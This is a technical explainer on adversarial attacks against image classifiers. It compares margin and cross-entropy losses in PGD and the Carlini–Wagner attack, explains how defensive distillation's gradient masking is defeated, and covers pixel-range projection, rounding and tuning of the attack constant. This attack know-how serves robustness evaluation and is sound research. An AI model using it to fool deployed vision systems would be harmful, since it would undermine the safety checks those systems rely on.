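Stopping early doesn't change robust accuracy on an ordinary network, because the attack has already succeeded. But the image may be only just over the boundary, where rounding its pixel values could undo the attack. Stopping early is also a problem on networks that add randomness to their computations, because their answers near a boundary vary from run to run. Cross-entropy is useful here because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable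 Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack and APGD. Cross-entropy was the best loss in their tests of randomised defences. An attacker who prefers the margin loss can raise $\kappa$ or leave out the cut-off, as Croce and Hein do.

### What the swap changes inside PGD

Without a cut-off, margin-loss PGD maximises $M = Z_m - Z_y$, where $m$ is the runner-up, the wrong class with the largest logit. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that this is a combination of two cross-entropies:

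$$Z_m - Z_y = -\log F_y - (-\log F_m)$$

Raising $M$ therefore means raising the true class's cross-entropy, as standard PGD does, while also lowering the runner-up's.

The gradients show how the steps differ. Differentiating $-\log F_y$ with respect to the pixels gives

$$\nabla(-\log F_y) = (F_y - 1)\,\nabla Z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} F_i\,\nabla Z_i$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $1 - F_y$ equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. Substituting that sum and collecting terms gives

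$$\nabla(-\log F_y) = \sum_{i \neq y} F_i\,(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_y)$$

Each term in brackets is the direction that closes the gap between one wrong class's logit and the true class's. Cross-entropy sums these directions over all the wrong classes, weighting each by that class's probability. The margin loss uses only the runner-up's direction, $\nabla Z_m - \nabla Z_y$, with a weight of 1.

With two classes, the sum has only one term, the margin gradient times the positive number $F_m$. The two versions of PGD therefore take identical steps from the same starting point on any two-class network, however confident it is, as they did in the linear example.

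That holds in exact arithmetic, but most networks run on 32-bit numbers, where 1.00000001 rounds to 1. If the true class leads by more than about 17 logits, $F_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the $\nabla Z_y$ term disappears, so the cross-entropy gradient points along $\nabla Z_m$ alone. At a lead of roughly 90 to 100, $F_m$ also rounds to zero and standard PGD stops. The margin loss avoids both problems because it never computes a probability.

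With three or more classes, the steps can differ even without rounding. In the earlier example, the logits are 4, 2 and 1, the first class is the true one, and the wrong classes have probabilities of 0.114 and 0.042. Suppose that raising some pixel closes the runner-up's gap at a rate of 1 but widens the third class's gap at a rate of 3. The margin loss depends only on the runner-up's gap, so PGD with that loss raises the pixel. Cross-entropy weights each class's rate by its probability, which gives $0.114 \times 1 - 0.042 \times 3 = -0.012$, so standard PGD lowers the pixel. The third class is less probable than the runner-up, but it outweighs the runner-up here because its gap changes three times as fast.

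The two losses can also disagree about which of two images is closer to fooling the network. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of one image, both within a budget of 8/255:

| | True class's probability | Best wrong class's probability | Cross-entropy | Logit gap $M$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | −0.40 | Attack fails |
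| Second version | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | +0.50 | Attack succeeds |

Cross-entropy is higher for the failed attack, where the eight remaining classes share almost half of the probability. This lowers the true class's probability without raising any wrong class above it. The logit gap avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit.

Liu and colleagues looked for more such cases on an adversarially trained network. They found 190 images on which PGD failed but a Carlini–Wagner attack confined to the same budget succeeded. Mean cross-entropy was higher for PGD's failures than for the Carlini–Wagner attack's successes, but they had selected these images because PGD failed on them. On another network, only PGD succeeded on 1.84% of the dataset, and only the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 1.57%. The margin loss measures success better than cross-entropy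 does, but it doesn't guarantee a better search, because the runner-up class may not be the easiest to reach.

### Defensive distillation

Rounding does matter in defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner set out to break. This defence trains two networks with the same architecture. The first trains on ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The second trains at the same temperature, but uses the first network's output probabilities as labels. After training, the second network is used with $T = 1$.

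During training, the second network has to produce confident probabilities even though its logits are divided by $T$, so it learns to make the logits about $T$ times larger. They stay large when the division is removed. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$. With logits this large, the probabilities of the wrong classes are usually so small that they round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the gradient zero too.

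Attacks that relied on probabilities therefore failed. In the original tests of the defence on MNIST, attack success fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image at $T = 100$. On MNIST, temperature had practically no correlation (−0.05) with the mean distance that their L2 attack found.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where the mean L2 distance for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still a small change to an image, but distillation did more there than the attack's 100% success rate suggests.

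The new attacks differed from earlier ones in several ways, but two further tests suggest that the loss was the decisive difference. L-BFGS, the optimiser Szegedy and colleagues used in their 2013 attack, no longer failed on the distilled network when Carlini and Wagner used it with their loss. They note that keeping cross-entropy but dividing the logits by $T$ would also work, since this undoes the enlargement. The same division did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why.

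Switching to logits isn't enough by itself, however. JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, failed on distilled networks even in the version that uses logits. It chooses pixels by comparing the rise in the target's logit with the total change in all the others. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, JSMA won't choose it, even though the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. The margin loss compares the target's logit only with the largest of the others.

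### Logit scale and the DLR loss

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number doesn't change its predictions, so ideally it shouldn't change the result of a robustness test either. Croce and Hein showed that it can change the result of PGD with cross-entropy. They attacked a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing its logits by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

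They raise the same objection to the margin loss. It grows in proportion to the logits, so in principle a defence could mask its gradients through extreme rescaling. Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{Z_m - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the logit gap $M$, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10, so the ratio stays the same. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because with the second-largest, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and have no gradient. The loss therefore needs at least three classes.

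This invariance adds little to the margin loss in sign-based PGD. Multiplying every logit by 10 also multiplies the margin gradient by 10, but its signs stay the same, so PGD takes the same steps. Scaling would cause trouble only if it pushed values outside the floating-point range. The original attack isn't much affected either, since multiplying the logits by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by 10, and the search over $c$ can compensate. However, $\kappa$ is a fixed gap between logits, so it is easier to reach on a network whose logits are large.

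Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, even when PGD uses only the gradient's signs. Doubling the logits in the three-class example to 8, 4 and 2 raises the runner-up's weight from 2.7 to 7.4 times the third class's. The sum for the pixel on which the two losses differed becomes positive, so standard PGD now moves that pixel in the same direction as it would with the margin loss. Larger logits thus make cross-entropy behave more like the margin loss, until rounding sets in.

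DLR does change PGD's steps, but for another reason. While the network still classifies the image correctly, with runner-up $m$ and third class $r$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\,\text{DLR} = \frac{1}{Z_y - Z_r}\Big[(\nabla Z_m - \nabla Z_y) - \rho\,(\nabla Z_r - \nabla Z_y)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{Z_y - Z_m}{Z_y - Z_r}$$

The first term in the square brackets is the margin gradient. DLR subtracts some of the gradient of the third class's logit from it, whereas cross-entropy would add some. The attack therefore pushes the third class's logit down while it pushes the runner-up's up. As the runner-up's logit approaches the true class's, $\rho$ goes to zero and the direction becomes that of the margin loss.

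Croce and Hein compared the margin loss with DLR on 43 L-infinity defences. With the best PGD settings, average robust accuracy was 50.42% under the margin loss and 50.47% under DLR. With APGD, DLR was the stronger attack, lowering average robust accuracy to 48.53%, compared with 49.46% for the margin loss. DLR's main advantage was in the worst cases, as the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker on a single network and never more than 5 points stronger. Rescaling doesn't change the signs of the margin gradient, so the large differences probably come from how DLR treats the third class.

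Results on the network from the rescaling demonstration support this reading, because avoiding probabilities was enough to fix the problem there. Across six PGD settings, cross-entropy never reduced the network's accuracy below 78.94%, compared with 81.30% on unaltered images. The margin loss reduced it to 40.21% without any rescaling, and DLR reduced it only to 44.45%.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested scaling more directly in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. They ran 20-step PGD on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using as the loss the gap between the true class and a chosen wrong class, computed from either plain logits or one of six rescaled versions. Plain logits did best, with 5,219 successes, and the targeted form of DLR came sixth of the seven, with 5,078. Plain logits succeeded on 143 images where DLR failed, while DLR succeeded on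 only 2 where plain logits failed. The attack was short and used a fixed step size, so the result doesn't contradict DLR's lead in APGD, but it gives no reason to rescale logits in ordinary PGD.

### Following one rival or several

A more serious weakness of the margin loss is that it targets only the wrong class that currently scores highest. Another class may score lower at the moment but be easier to reach within the budget. Gao and colleagues therefore attack each wrong class separately and keep the best result. With 20-step PGD, this raised the success rate from 49.13% to 51.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.55% to 76.52% on CIFAR-100. Some of that gain may come from making more attempts, because the method needs a run for every wrong class. Gao and colleagues also found that attacking only the three most probable wrong classes worked about 99% as well as attacking all of them.

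Xie and colleagues still use a single run, but their loss is the gap in probabilities, $F_m - F_y$. This is the untargeted counterpart of $f_2$, one of the worst losses in the 2016 test. Yet on each of 29 highly ranked defences, PGD with this loss gave lower robust accuracy than PGD with cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR. The improvement over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and was largest on ImageNet.

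The reversal makes sense given what changed between the two tests. The flat start that ruined $f_2$ made it impossible to choose a good $c$, and PGD has no $c$. The gradient also has a useful form:

$$\nabla(F_m - F_y) = F_y\,\nabla(-\log F_y) - F_m\,\nabla(-\log F_m)$$

The margin gradient is the same expression with both weights equal to 1. Early in an attack, $F_y$ is much larger than $F_m$, so the true class's cross-entropy dominates and the attack pushes toward several wrong classes at once. At the boundary the weights are equal, so the gradient has the same direction as the margin loss's. Being able to push toward several classes should matter less when the attacker fixes the wrong class in advance. That fits with Gao and colleagues' test, where the probability gap had 5,172 successes, second to plain logits. The loss still depends on probabilities, so rounding could make it fail on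 a network with very large logits.

Liu and colleagues also start from the probability gap but argue that maximising it directly tends to leave the attack in a local optimum. Their attack, SDM, first lowers the true class's probability. It then maximises a ratio whose numerator is the probability gap and whose denominator is designed to push down the second most probable class, then the third, and so on. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images after 500 steps, compared with 56.55% for PGD and 56.28% for the Carlini–Wagner attack within the same budget. Like DLR, SDM suppresses the weaker competing classes, whereas Xie and colleagues' loss initially promotes them. Both approaches beat the plain margin loss in their own papers' tests.

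## Keeping pixels valid: variable substitution, clipping and projection

PGD enforces the pixel range and the budget in the same step, so it is easy to treat them as one limit. Mądry and colleagues write that step as a projection onto the allowed changes around an image, and their formula omits the pixel range. The original Carlini–Wagner attack handles the two limits separately. Its tanh substitution keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 but would allow a black image to turn white. Only the distance penalty discourages large changes, so with a large $c$ the attack can produce an image at almost any distance from the original.

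### Three ways to enforce the pixel range

Carlini and Wagner used the same MNIST test to compare three methods of enforcing the pixel range as they used to compare losses. The methods were otherwise identical, and all three kept the distance penalty and the search over $c$.

**Projection** takes an ordinary gradient step and then clips each pixel to the nearest valid value. Unlike PGD, it doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner warned that it can work poorly with optimisers that use information from earlier steps, such as Adam, because clipping changes the image without updating that information. If Adam has pushed a pixel against its upper limit for a long time and the gradient then reverses at the same strength, the pixel stays at the limit until Adam's running average of the gradient changes sign. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, that takes seven steps.

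**Clipping inside the objective** leaves the optimiser's variable free and clips only the network's input, replacing $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. This doesn't disturb the optimiser, but it makes the loss flat wherever a pixel's free value is outside the valid range. If that value is 1.3, the network receives 1, as it would at 1.2 or 1.4, so the loss gives no gradient for moving the pixel back, even if 0.9 would be better. The distance term, which the printed formula doesn't clip, still pulls the value back, whether or not that reduces the loss.

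**Substitution** replaces each pixel with a function of a new variable $w_i$:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The values of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$. The optimiser can therefore change $w_i$ freely without clipping.

With the margin loss, all three methods succeeded on every image. Their mean L2 distances were:

| Target class | Substitution | Clipping inside the objective | Projection |
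|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Clipping inside the objective increased the distance by 12% to 24% compared with substitution, which fits the concern about flat spots. The results didn't support the concern about projection, even though the test used Adam. Projection was within 1% of substitution for the easiest target and about 2% better for the other two. It also gave a lower mean distance than substitution for a random target with each of the other three losses that always succeeded. A delay of a few steps probably matters little in a run of 10,000.

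Carlini and Wagner still chose substitution for their final L2 attack. It is the most recognisable part of the algorithm, but these results show that it isn't what makes the attack strong. The combination they warned about is still in use. *TAO* (2025), a paper on verifying neural-network computations, attacks a network's intermediate values by maximising a logit gap with Adam and clipping after every step.

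### What substitution costs at a black pixel

The tanh curve is nearly flat at both ends, so pixels that start out fully black or fully white are slow to change. At exactly 0 or 1 they couldn't even start, because the corresponding $w_i$ would be infinite. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, the public code for the L2 attack, avoids this by shrinking the image very slightly. The code scales pixels to run from −0.5 to 0.5, and computes the starting variable as $\text{arctanh}(1.999999\,x)$. For a black pixel this gives

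$$w = \text{arctanh}(-0.9999995) \approx -7.6$$

To brighten a black pixel by 0.1, from −0.5 to −0.4, the attack has to raise $\tanh(w)$ to −0.8, which requires increasing $w$ by about 6.5, to about −1.1. Adam changes a variable by roughly the learning rate at each step, so with a learning rate of 0.01 this takes about 650 full steps. The first 480 or so brighten the pixel by only 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image file. A pixel that starts 0.02 above black, or about five levels, needs only 95 steps for the same increase of 0.1.

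The gradient shrinks too. By the chain rule, the gradient for $w$ equals the gradient for the pixel multiplied by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \tanh^2(w)\big)$$

This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for a black one. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a constant pixel gradient of 1, plain gradient descent would therefore need about 100 million steps to brighten the black pixel by 0.1.

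Adam mostly compensates for this shrinkage, because it divides each variable's average gradient by its recent typical size. A consistently tiny gradient then produces the same step as a consistently large one. But Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, usually $10^{-8}$, to avoid dividing by zero. Its steps stay close to full size only if the gradient keeps its sign and is much larger than this constant. For a black pixel, this means the gradient before shrinkage has to be well above 0.02.

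Adam's steps can be much smaller than full size early in the search over $c$. The distance term contributes almost nothing to the gradient at the original image, so nearly all of it comes from $c$ times the margin loss. The code starts with $c = 0.001$. If the logit gap changes at a rate of 1 with the pixel, the gradient for $w$ is then $5 \times 10^{-10}$, and Adam's steps are only about 5% of full size. Larger values of $c$ remove the problem.

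In the 2016 test, the three losses that use probabilities directly succeeded for a random target 44%, 44% and 55% of the time with substitution, compared with 74%, 74% and 71% with projection. Substitution may have done worse because most MNIST pixels are black, and at those pixels it shrinks these losses' already tiny starting gradients by another factor of two million.

Carlini and Wagner describe substitution as a smoothed form of clipping that removes the risk of getting stuck. In 32-bit arithmetic, the risk is smaller but remains. When $w$ is below about −9, $\tanh(w)$ rounds to exactly −1 and its gradient becomes zero. A black pixel starts at $w = −7.6$, so if darkening it lowers the loss, 140 full steps are enough to bring its gradient to zero. The pixel then stays black for the rest of the round, even if brightening it would later help.

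The slow start matters more in short runs. After 100 steps at the default learning rate, a black pixel would brighten by less than two millionths. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, gave the attack only 20 steps for each value of $c$ on MNIST, but used a learning rate of 0.5. At that rate, about 13 full steps brighten a black pixel by 0.1.

### Projecting onto the pixel range and the budget

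PGD has no such slow start, because it changes the pixels directly. After each step it has to return the image to the allowed set, ideally to the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance, which is what "projection" means. For L-infinity distance this is easy. The budget allows each pixel to lie between $x_i - \epsilon$ and $x_i + \epsilon$, so the two limits combine into one interval per pixel:

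$$\max(0,\, x_i - \epsilon) \;\leq\; x_i' \;\leq\; \min(1,\, x_i + \epsilon)$$

The limits apply to each pixel separately, so clipping each one to its interval gives the nearest allowed image. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD's clipping as a projection onto the set of images that satisfy both the perturbation budget and the pixel range. Liang and colleagues prove that applying the two limits one after the other gives the same result in either order. For example, suppose a step moves a pixel from its original value of 0.98 to 1.05, with a budget of 8/255. Applying the budget first reduces it to 1.011, and the pixel range then reduces it to 1. Applying the pixel range first gives 1 immediately, which is already within the budget.

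L2 distance is harder because the pixels share one budget, $\epsilon$. Projecting onto the L2 ball (the set of all points within $\epsilon$ of the original) means shrinking the whole change until its length is $\epsilon$. Clipping afterwards can leave part of that budget unused. For example, if an image has two black pixels, at (0, 0), and $\epsilon = 1$, a step might lead to (−2, 1). The length of this change is 2.24, so projecting onto the ball gives (−0.894, 0.447). Most of that change darkens the first pixel, which is already black, so clipping removes it and gives (0, 0.447). This image is valid, but the allowed image nearest to (−2, 1) is (0, 1).

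Clipping first gives the right answer here, but it can fail in other cases. With two mid-grey pixels at (0.5, 0.5), a budget of 0.6 and a proposed change of (2, 0.4), clipping reduces the change to (0.5, 0.4), and shrinking that to length 0.6 gives (0.469, 0.375). The allowed change nearest to the proposed one is (0.5, 0.332), which keeps the first pixel at its limit and shortens only the second change.

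Liang and colleagues prove that clipping pixels to their valid range and shrinking the change to fit the budget always produces an allowed image, in either order. Both steps only move pixels toward their original values, so the second step can't push the image back over the budget or out of the pixel range. In their experiments, clipping first approximated the exact projection much better. AutoAttack's APGD clips first, while Zhang and colleagues' L2 version of PGD shrinks first.

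Repeated steps correct much of the error. Suppose that PGD starts at (0, 0) and every step points along (−2, 1). Even with the worse order, steps of length 0.1 bring the image to about (0, 0.996), almost the full budget, but steps of length 0.5 bring it only to about (0, 0.93). Zhang and colleagues used steps of half the budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their attack could leave several percent of the budget unused when many pixels are at their limits.

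The exact L2 projection isn't much more difficult. For a proposed change $v$, it is

$$\delta_i = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{v_i}{1+\lambda},\; -x_i,\; 1 - x_i\right)$$

where $\text{clip}(a, l, u)$ moves $a$ to the nearest value between $l$ and $u$, and $\lambda$ is the smallest non-negative number for which the change fits the budget. A one-dimensional search finds $\lambda$. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) derives exact projections for several distances by attaching a multiplier like $\lambda$ to the budget.

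The error is most serious for L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. *Mind the box* (2021) explains that the pixel range cuts off more of the allowed set under L1 than under L2 or L-infinity because typical L1 budgets are much larger (12, compared with 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity). An L1 projection that ignores the pixel range might put the whole budget of 12 on one pixel, which can change by at most 1, and clipping would remove the rest.

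Recent L1 attacks enforce these limits differently. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) still applies them in sequence, clipping first and projecting onto the L1 ball last, and runs the exact projection as a check. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) projects exactly after every step when it limits the change to each pixel. Clipping only the finished image wouldn't be equivalent, because the optimiser could not reassign the discarded budget to other pixels.

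### Substitution in fixed-budget attacks, projection in minimum-distance attacks

Neither method belongs to only one of the optimisation problems. A tanh function can enforce a budget if its range matches the budget. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) lists the form $x + \epsilon \tanh(s)$, which keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of the original but can still take it outside the valid range. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) enforces both limits by stretching tanh over the combined interval for each pixel. With $l_i$ and $u_i$ as the ends of that interval,

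$$x_i' = l_i + (u_i - l_i)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

*Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) uses the same idea but starts each pixel in the middle of its interval, where tanh is steepest. With a budget of 8/255, a black pixel starts at 4/255. This avoids the slow start, but the attack no longer begins at the original image. The construction works for L-infinity because the valid pixel range and the budget both apply to each pixel separately. No pixel-by-pixel function can enforce an L2 budget, because the change allowed to one pixel depends on the changes to all the others.

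Minimum-distance attacks can also work without the tanh substitution and find adversarial examples about as close as Carlini–Wagner's. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, introduced DDN, which clips pixels to their valid range after every step. It shrinks its working distance after each success and expands it after each failure. With 1,000 steps, its mean L2 distance was 1.42 on MNIST and 0.148 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.40 and 0.154 for the original Carlini–Wagner attack with up to 90,000 steps. DDN also uses a different loss and has no $c$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

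FAB, the minimum-distance attack in AutoAttack, enforces the pixel range within its own projection step. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), it approximates the boundary between two classes with a flat surface and computes the nearest valid image on that surface. If the surface contains no valid image, FAB moves to the corner of the pixel range closest to the surface. Finding a tanh function rather than a clipping step in a paper's code is therefore only weak evidence that its experiments used the original Carlini–Wagner attack.

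### Rounding to 256 levels

All of these methods produce real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the optimisation and round to the nearest whole number at the end, which they note slightly degrades the adversarial example. If rounding makes the attack fail, they try to repair it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed in their experiments. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after these steps. But the public L2 code neither rounds nor repairs, so distances computed directly from its output may be for images that an ordinary file can't store exactly.

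Rounding shifts each value by up to half a level, or about 0.002. Zhang and colleagues treat these shifts as random noise. If $d$ is the L2 length of a change before rounding and $n$ is the number of values in the image, the expected squared length afterwards is approximately

$$d^2 + \frac{n}{12 \times 255^2}$$

The noise alone has a length of about 0.03 on MNIST, 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on ImageNet images of 299 × 299 pixels. For comparison, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack had a mean distance of 0.32 on ImageNet images of that size.

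The formula assumes that changes are large compared with one level. Rounding erases smaller changes instead of adding noise. If an attack spread a change of length 0.32 evenly over all 268,203 values of such an image, each value would move by 0.16 of a level, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Real changes are less uniform, so some survive, but losing even a small part of the change can undo an attack that stops just past the boundary.

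Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks with and without rounding. For the original Carlini–Wagner attack they used a short version, with five values of $c$ and 20 steps for each. They ran 100 steps of L2 PGD at several budgets and kept the smallest successful distance. The mean distances over successful attacks were:

| Dataset | Original attack, unrounded | Original attack, rounded | L2 PGD, unrounded | L2 PGD, rounded |
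|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.93 | 1.94 | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.11 | 1.85 |

Rounding hardly matters on MNIST, where the images are small and the changes are large. On ImageNet, it greatly affects the results for small perturbations. Without rounding, the original attack fooled the network within an L2 distance of 1 on 23% of images, and PGD did so on 61%. Rounding reduced both figures to zero.

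Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found that rounding affected 14 of the 20 attack tools they tested, for example by cutting one success rate from 100% to 10%. For eight tools, the success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. They conclude that the problem is far more serious than people had thought. Their results are consistent with Carlini and Wagner's milder description, which applies to an attack with a repair step.

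Rounding during the attack works better than rounding at the end, because later steps can correct for the effects of rounding. DDN rounds at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested both options with their attack, which moves along the boundary to reduce distance. After 20 steps on ImageNet, its mean distance was 1.44 with rounding only at the end and 0.41 with rounding at every step.

Rounding to whole pixel levels affects fixed-budget L-infinity attacks less. A budget of 8/255 is exactly eight levels, so rounding can change a pixel by at most a sixteenth of the budget and can never take it over the limit. A budget of 0.03, which is also common, equals 7.65 levels, so a pixel that uses all of it rounds to a change of eight levels, slightly more than the budget allows.

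## Tuning the constant c, the optimiser and the number of steps

The original Carlini–Wagner attack spends most of its computation finding a good value of $c$, the constant that weights the margin loss against distance. With the public code's default settings, it attacks each image with nine different values of $c$ and keeps the nearest adversarial example. PGD has no $c$ and needs only one run, but its result depends on a step size that the researcher usually has to choose.

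### What c controls

In the MNIST test described earlier, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while values above 1 gave images further from the originals. The best values therefore lay between about 0.1 and 1.

In the linear example from earlier, the logit gap at the image is $m = 2$ and the gradient has norm $\|w\|_2 = 4$. The weighted loss pushes the image toward the boundary with a constant strength of $4c$, against a pull from the squared distance that grows to 1 at the boundary. The image gets there only if

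$$c \;\geq\; \frac{2m}{\|w\|_2^2} = \frac{4}{16} = 0.25$$

With a smaller $c$, the attack stops at a distance of $2c$. With a $c$ of 100, the push is 400, so the distance term has almost no effect on the path. This does no harm in the linear example, where only one direction leads to the boundary. On a real network, it causes the greedy first steps mentioned earlier, which may lead to a distant part of the boundary. After the image crosses, the margin loss is zero and the distance term pulls the image straight back toward the original. The attack then tends to stay near the part of the boundary it crossed.

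With the smallest $c$ that works, the two terms have similar strengths near the boundary, so gradient descent reduces both together. Carlini and Wagner compared this choice with the best value of $c$ for each image and found that the distance was at most 5% larger in 70% of cases, and at most 30% larger in 98%. Even with the best $c$, the attack may find an image that is further from the original than the nearest adversarial example.

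### The search in the public code

The L2 code by Carlini looks for the smallest successful $c$ as follows:

1. Set $c$ to 0.001.
2. Start at the original image, take 10,000 steps with Adam, and record the nearest adversarial example along the way.
3. If no round has succeeded yet, multiply $c$ by 10.
4. Otherwise, set $c$ halfway between the largest value that failed (or zero, if none did) and the smallest that succeeded.
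5. Reset the image and Adam's internal averages, and go back to step 2 until nine rounds are complete.

On the linear example, with each round minimising the objective exactly, the search goes like this:

| Round | c | Distance reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Failure |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Failure |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Failure |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | Success |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Success |
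| 6 | 0.325 | 0.5 | Success |
| 7 | 0.2125 | 0.425 | Failure |
| 8 | 0.26875 | 0.5 | Success |
| 9 | 0.240625 | 0.481 | Failure |

The search narrows the smallest successful $c$ to between 0.240625 and 0.26875. The last five rounds don't improve the distance here, because exact minimisation gives a distance of 0.5 for any sufficiently large $c$. They are useful on real networks, where a smaller $c$ often gives an image closer to the original.

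A real run could also succeed in round nine. The code counts a round as successful if any image produced during it fools the network, even if the final one doesn't. Adam's momentum could carry the image slightly past the minimum at 0.481 and over the boundary at 0.5, which would give an adversarial example. The code also returns the nearest adversarial example from all nine rounds, so its result is at least as good as the one from the smallest successful $c$.

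Nine rounds don't always allow a precise search. For an image that needs a $c$ of 32, the search takes six rounds to get from 0.001 to 100, and the remaining three only narrow the value to between 21.25 and 32.5. If every round fails, the last value tried is 100,000, which is below the average of $10^6$ that Carlini and Wagner reported for the loss $f_4$ in their 20-round comparison of losses. When the user asks for ten or more rounds, the code uses the last one to repeat the smallest successful $c$.

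### Why a fixed c is unsafe

Skipping the search would cut the attack's computation by a factor of nine, but no single $c$ suits every image. Rony and colleagues, who introduced DDN, ran the original attack on MNIST and found that the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ (about 0.0005 to 32). Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. The linear formula may explain why. If $d = m/\|w\|_2$ is the distance to the boundary, the smallest successful $c$ is $2d/\|w\|_2$. Adversarial training is designed to increase $d$, and it often also makes the logits less sensitive to the pixels, which lowers $\|w\|_2$. Both changes raise the smallest successful $c$.

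The $c$ that an attack needs also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by a positive number $a$ has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by $a$, so the $c$ needed is divided by $a$. In the linear example, dividing all the logits by 10 raises the $c$ needed from 0.25 to 2.5. The nearest adversarial example is still at a distance of 0.5, but an attack with $c$ fixed at 1 would stop at 0.2 and fail, so a defence could look robust simply because its logits are small.

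When logits are large, a fixed $c$ can instead be too large. Defensive distillation made the logits of Carlini and Wagner's network about 83 times larger on average. If scale were the only change, an image that had needed a $c$ of 0.25 would need only 0.003 after distillation. An attack with $c$ fixed at 1 would still succeed, but its $c$ would be more than 300 times larger than necessary, so it might return an image farther from the original than it needs to be.

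### Adam and the sign of the gradient

It is common to say that PGD follows the sign of the gradient while the original Carlini–Wagner attack follows the gradient itself. This is only partly right, because the original attack uses Adam, whose first step is almost a sign step. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each variable's gradient and a running average $\hat v$ of its square, both corrected for starting at zero. With learning rate $\eta$, it updates the variable $w_i$ by

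$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + 10^{-8}}$$

After one gradient $g_i$, Adam's averages are $g_i$ and $g_i^2$, so its first step is $-\eta\, g_i/(|g_i| + 10^{-8})$. This is almost exactly $-\eta\,\text{sign}(g_i)$ unless the gradient is tiny. The code resets Adam each time it changes $c$, so every round begins with such a step.

Adam's later steps differ from sign steps. Suppose a variable's gradient is 1 at the first step and −0.5 at the second. A sign method would take a full step back. With its usual settings, Adam continues in the original direction at about 27% of full length, because its running average of the gradients is still positive. If the gradient keeps switching between 1 and −1, Adam's steps shrink to about 5% of full length, while sign steps keep alternating at full length.

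The tanh substitution also means that Adam's first step barely moves a black pixel (the slow start described earlier), whereas PGD's sign step moves black and grey pixels by the same amount.

PGD doesn't always use signs either. Croce and Hein explain that it takes the steepest step for the distance that limits the attack. If no pixel value may change by more than $\alpha$ in one step, the loss rises fastest when each value moves by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the step has a fixed L2 length $\alpha$ instead, the steepest direction is the gradient $g$, so L2 PGD moves by $\alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.

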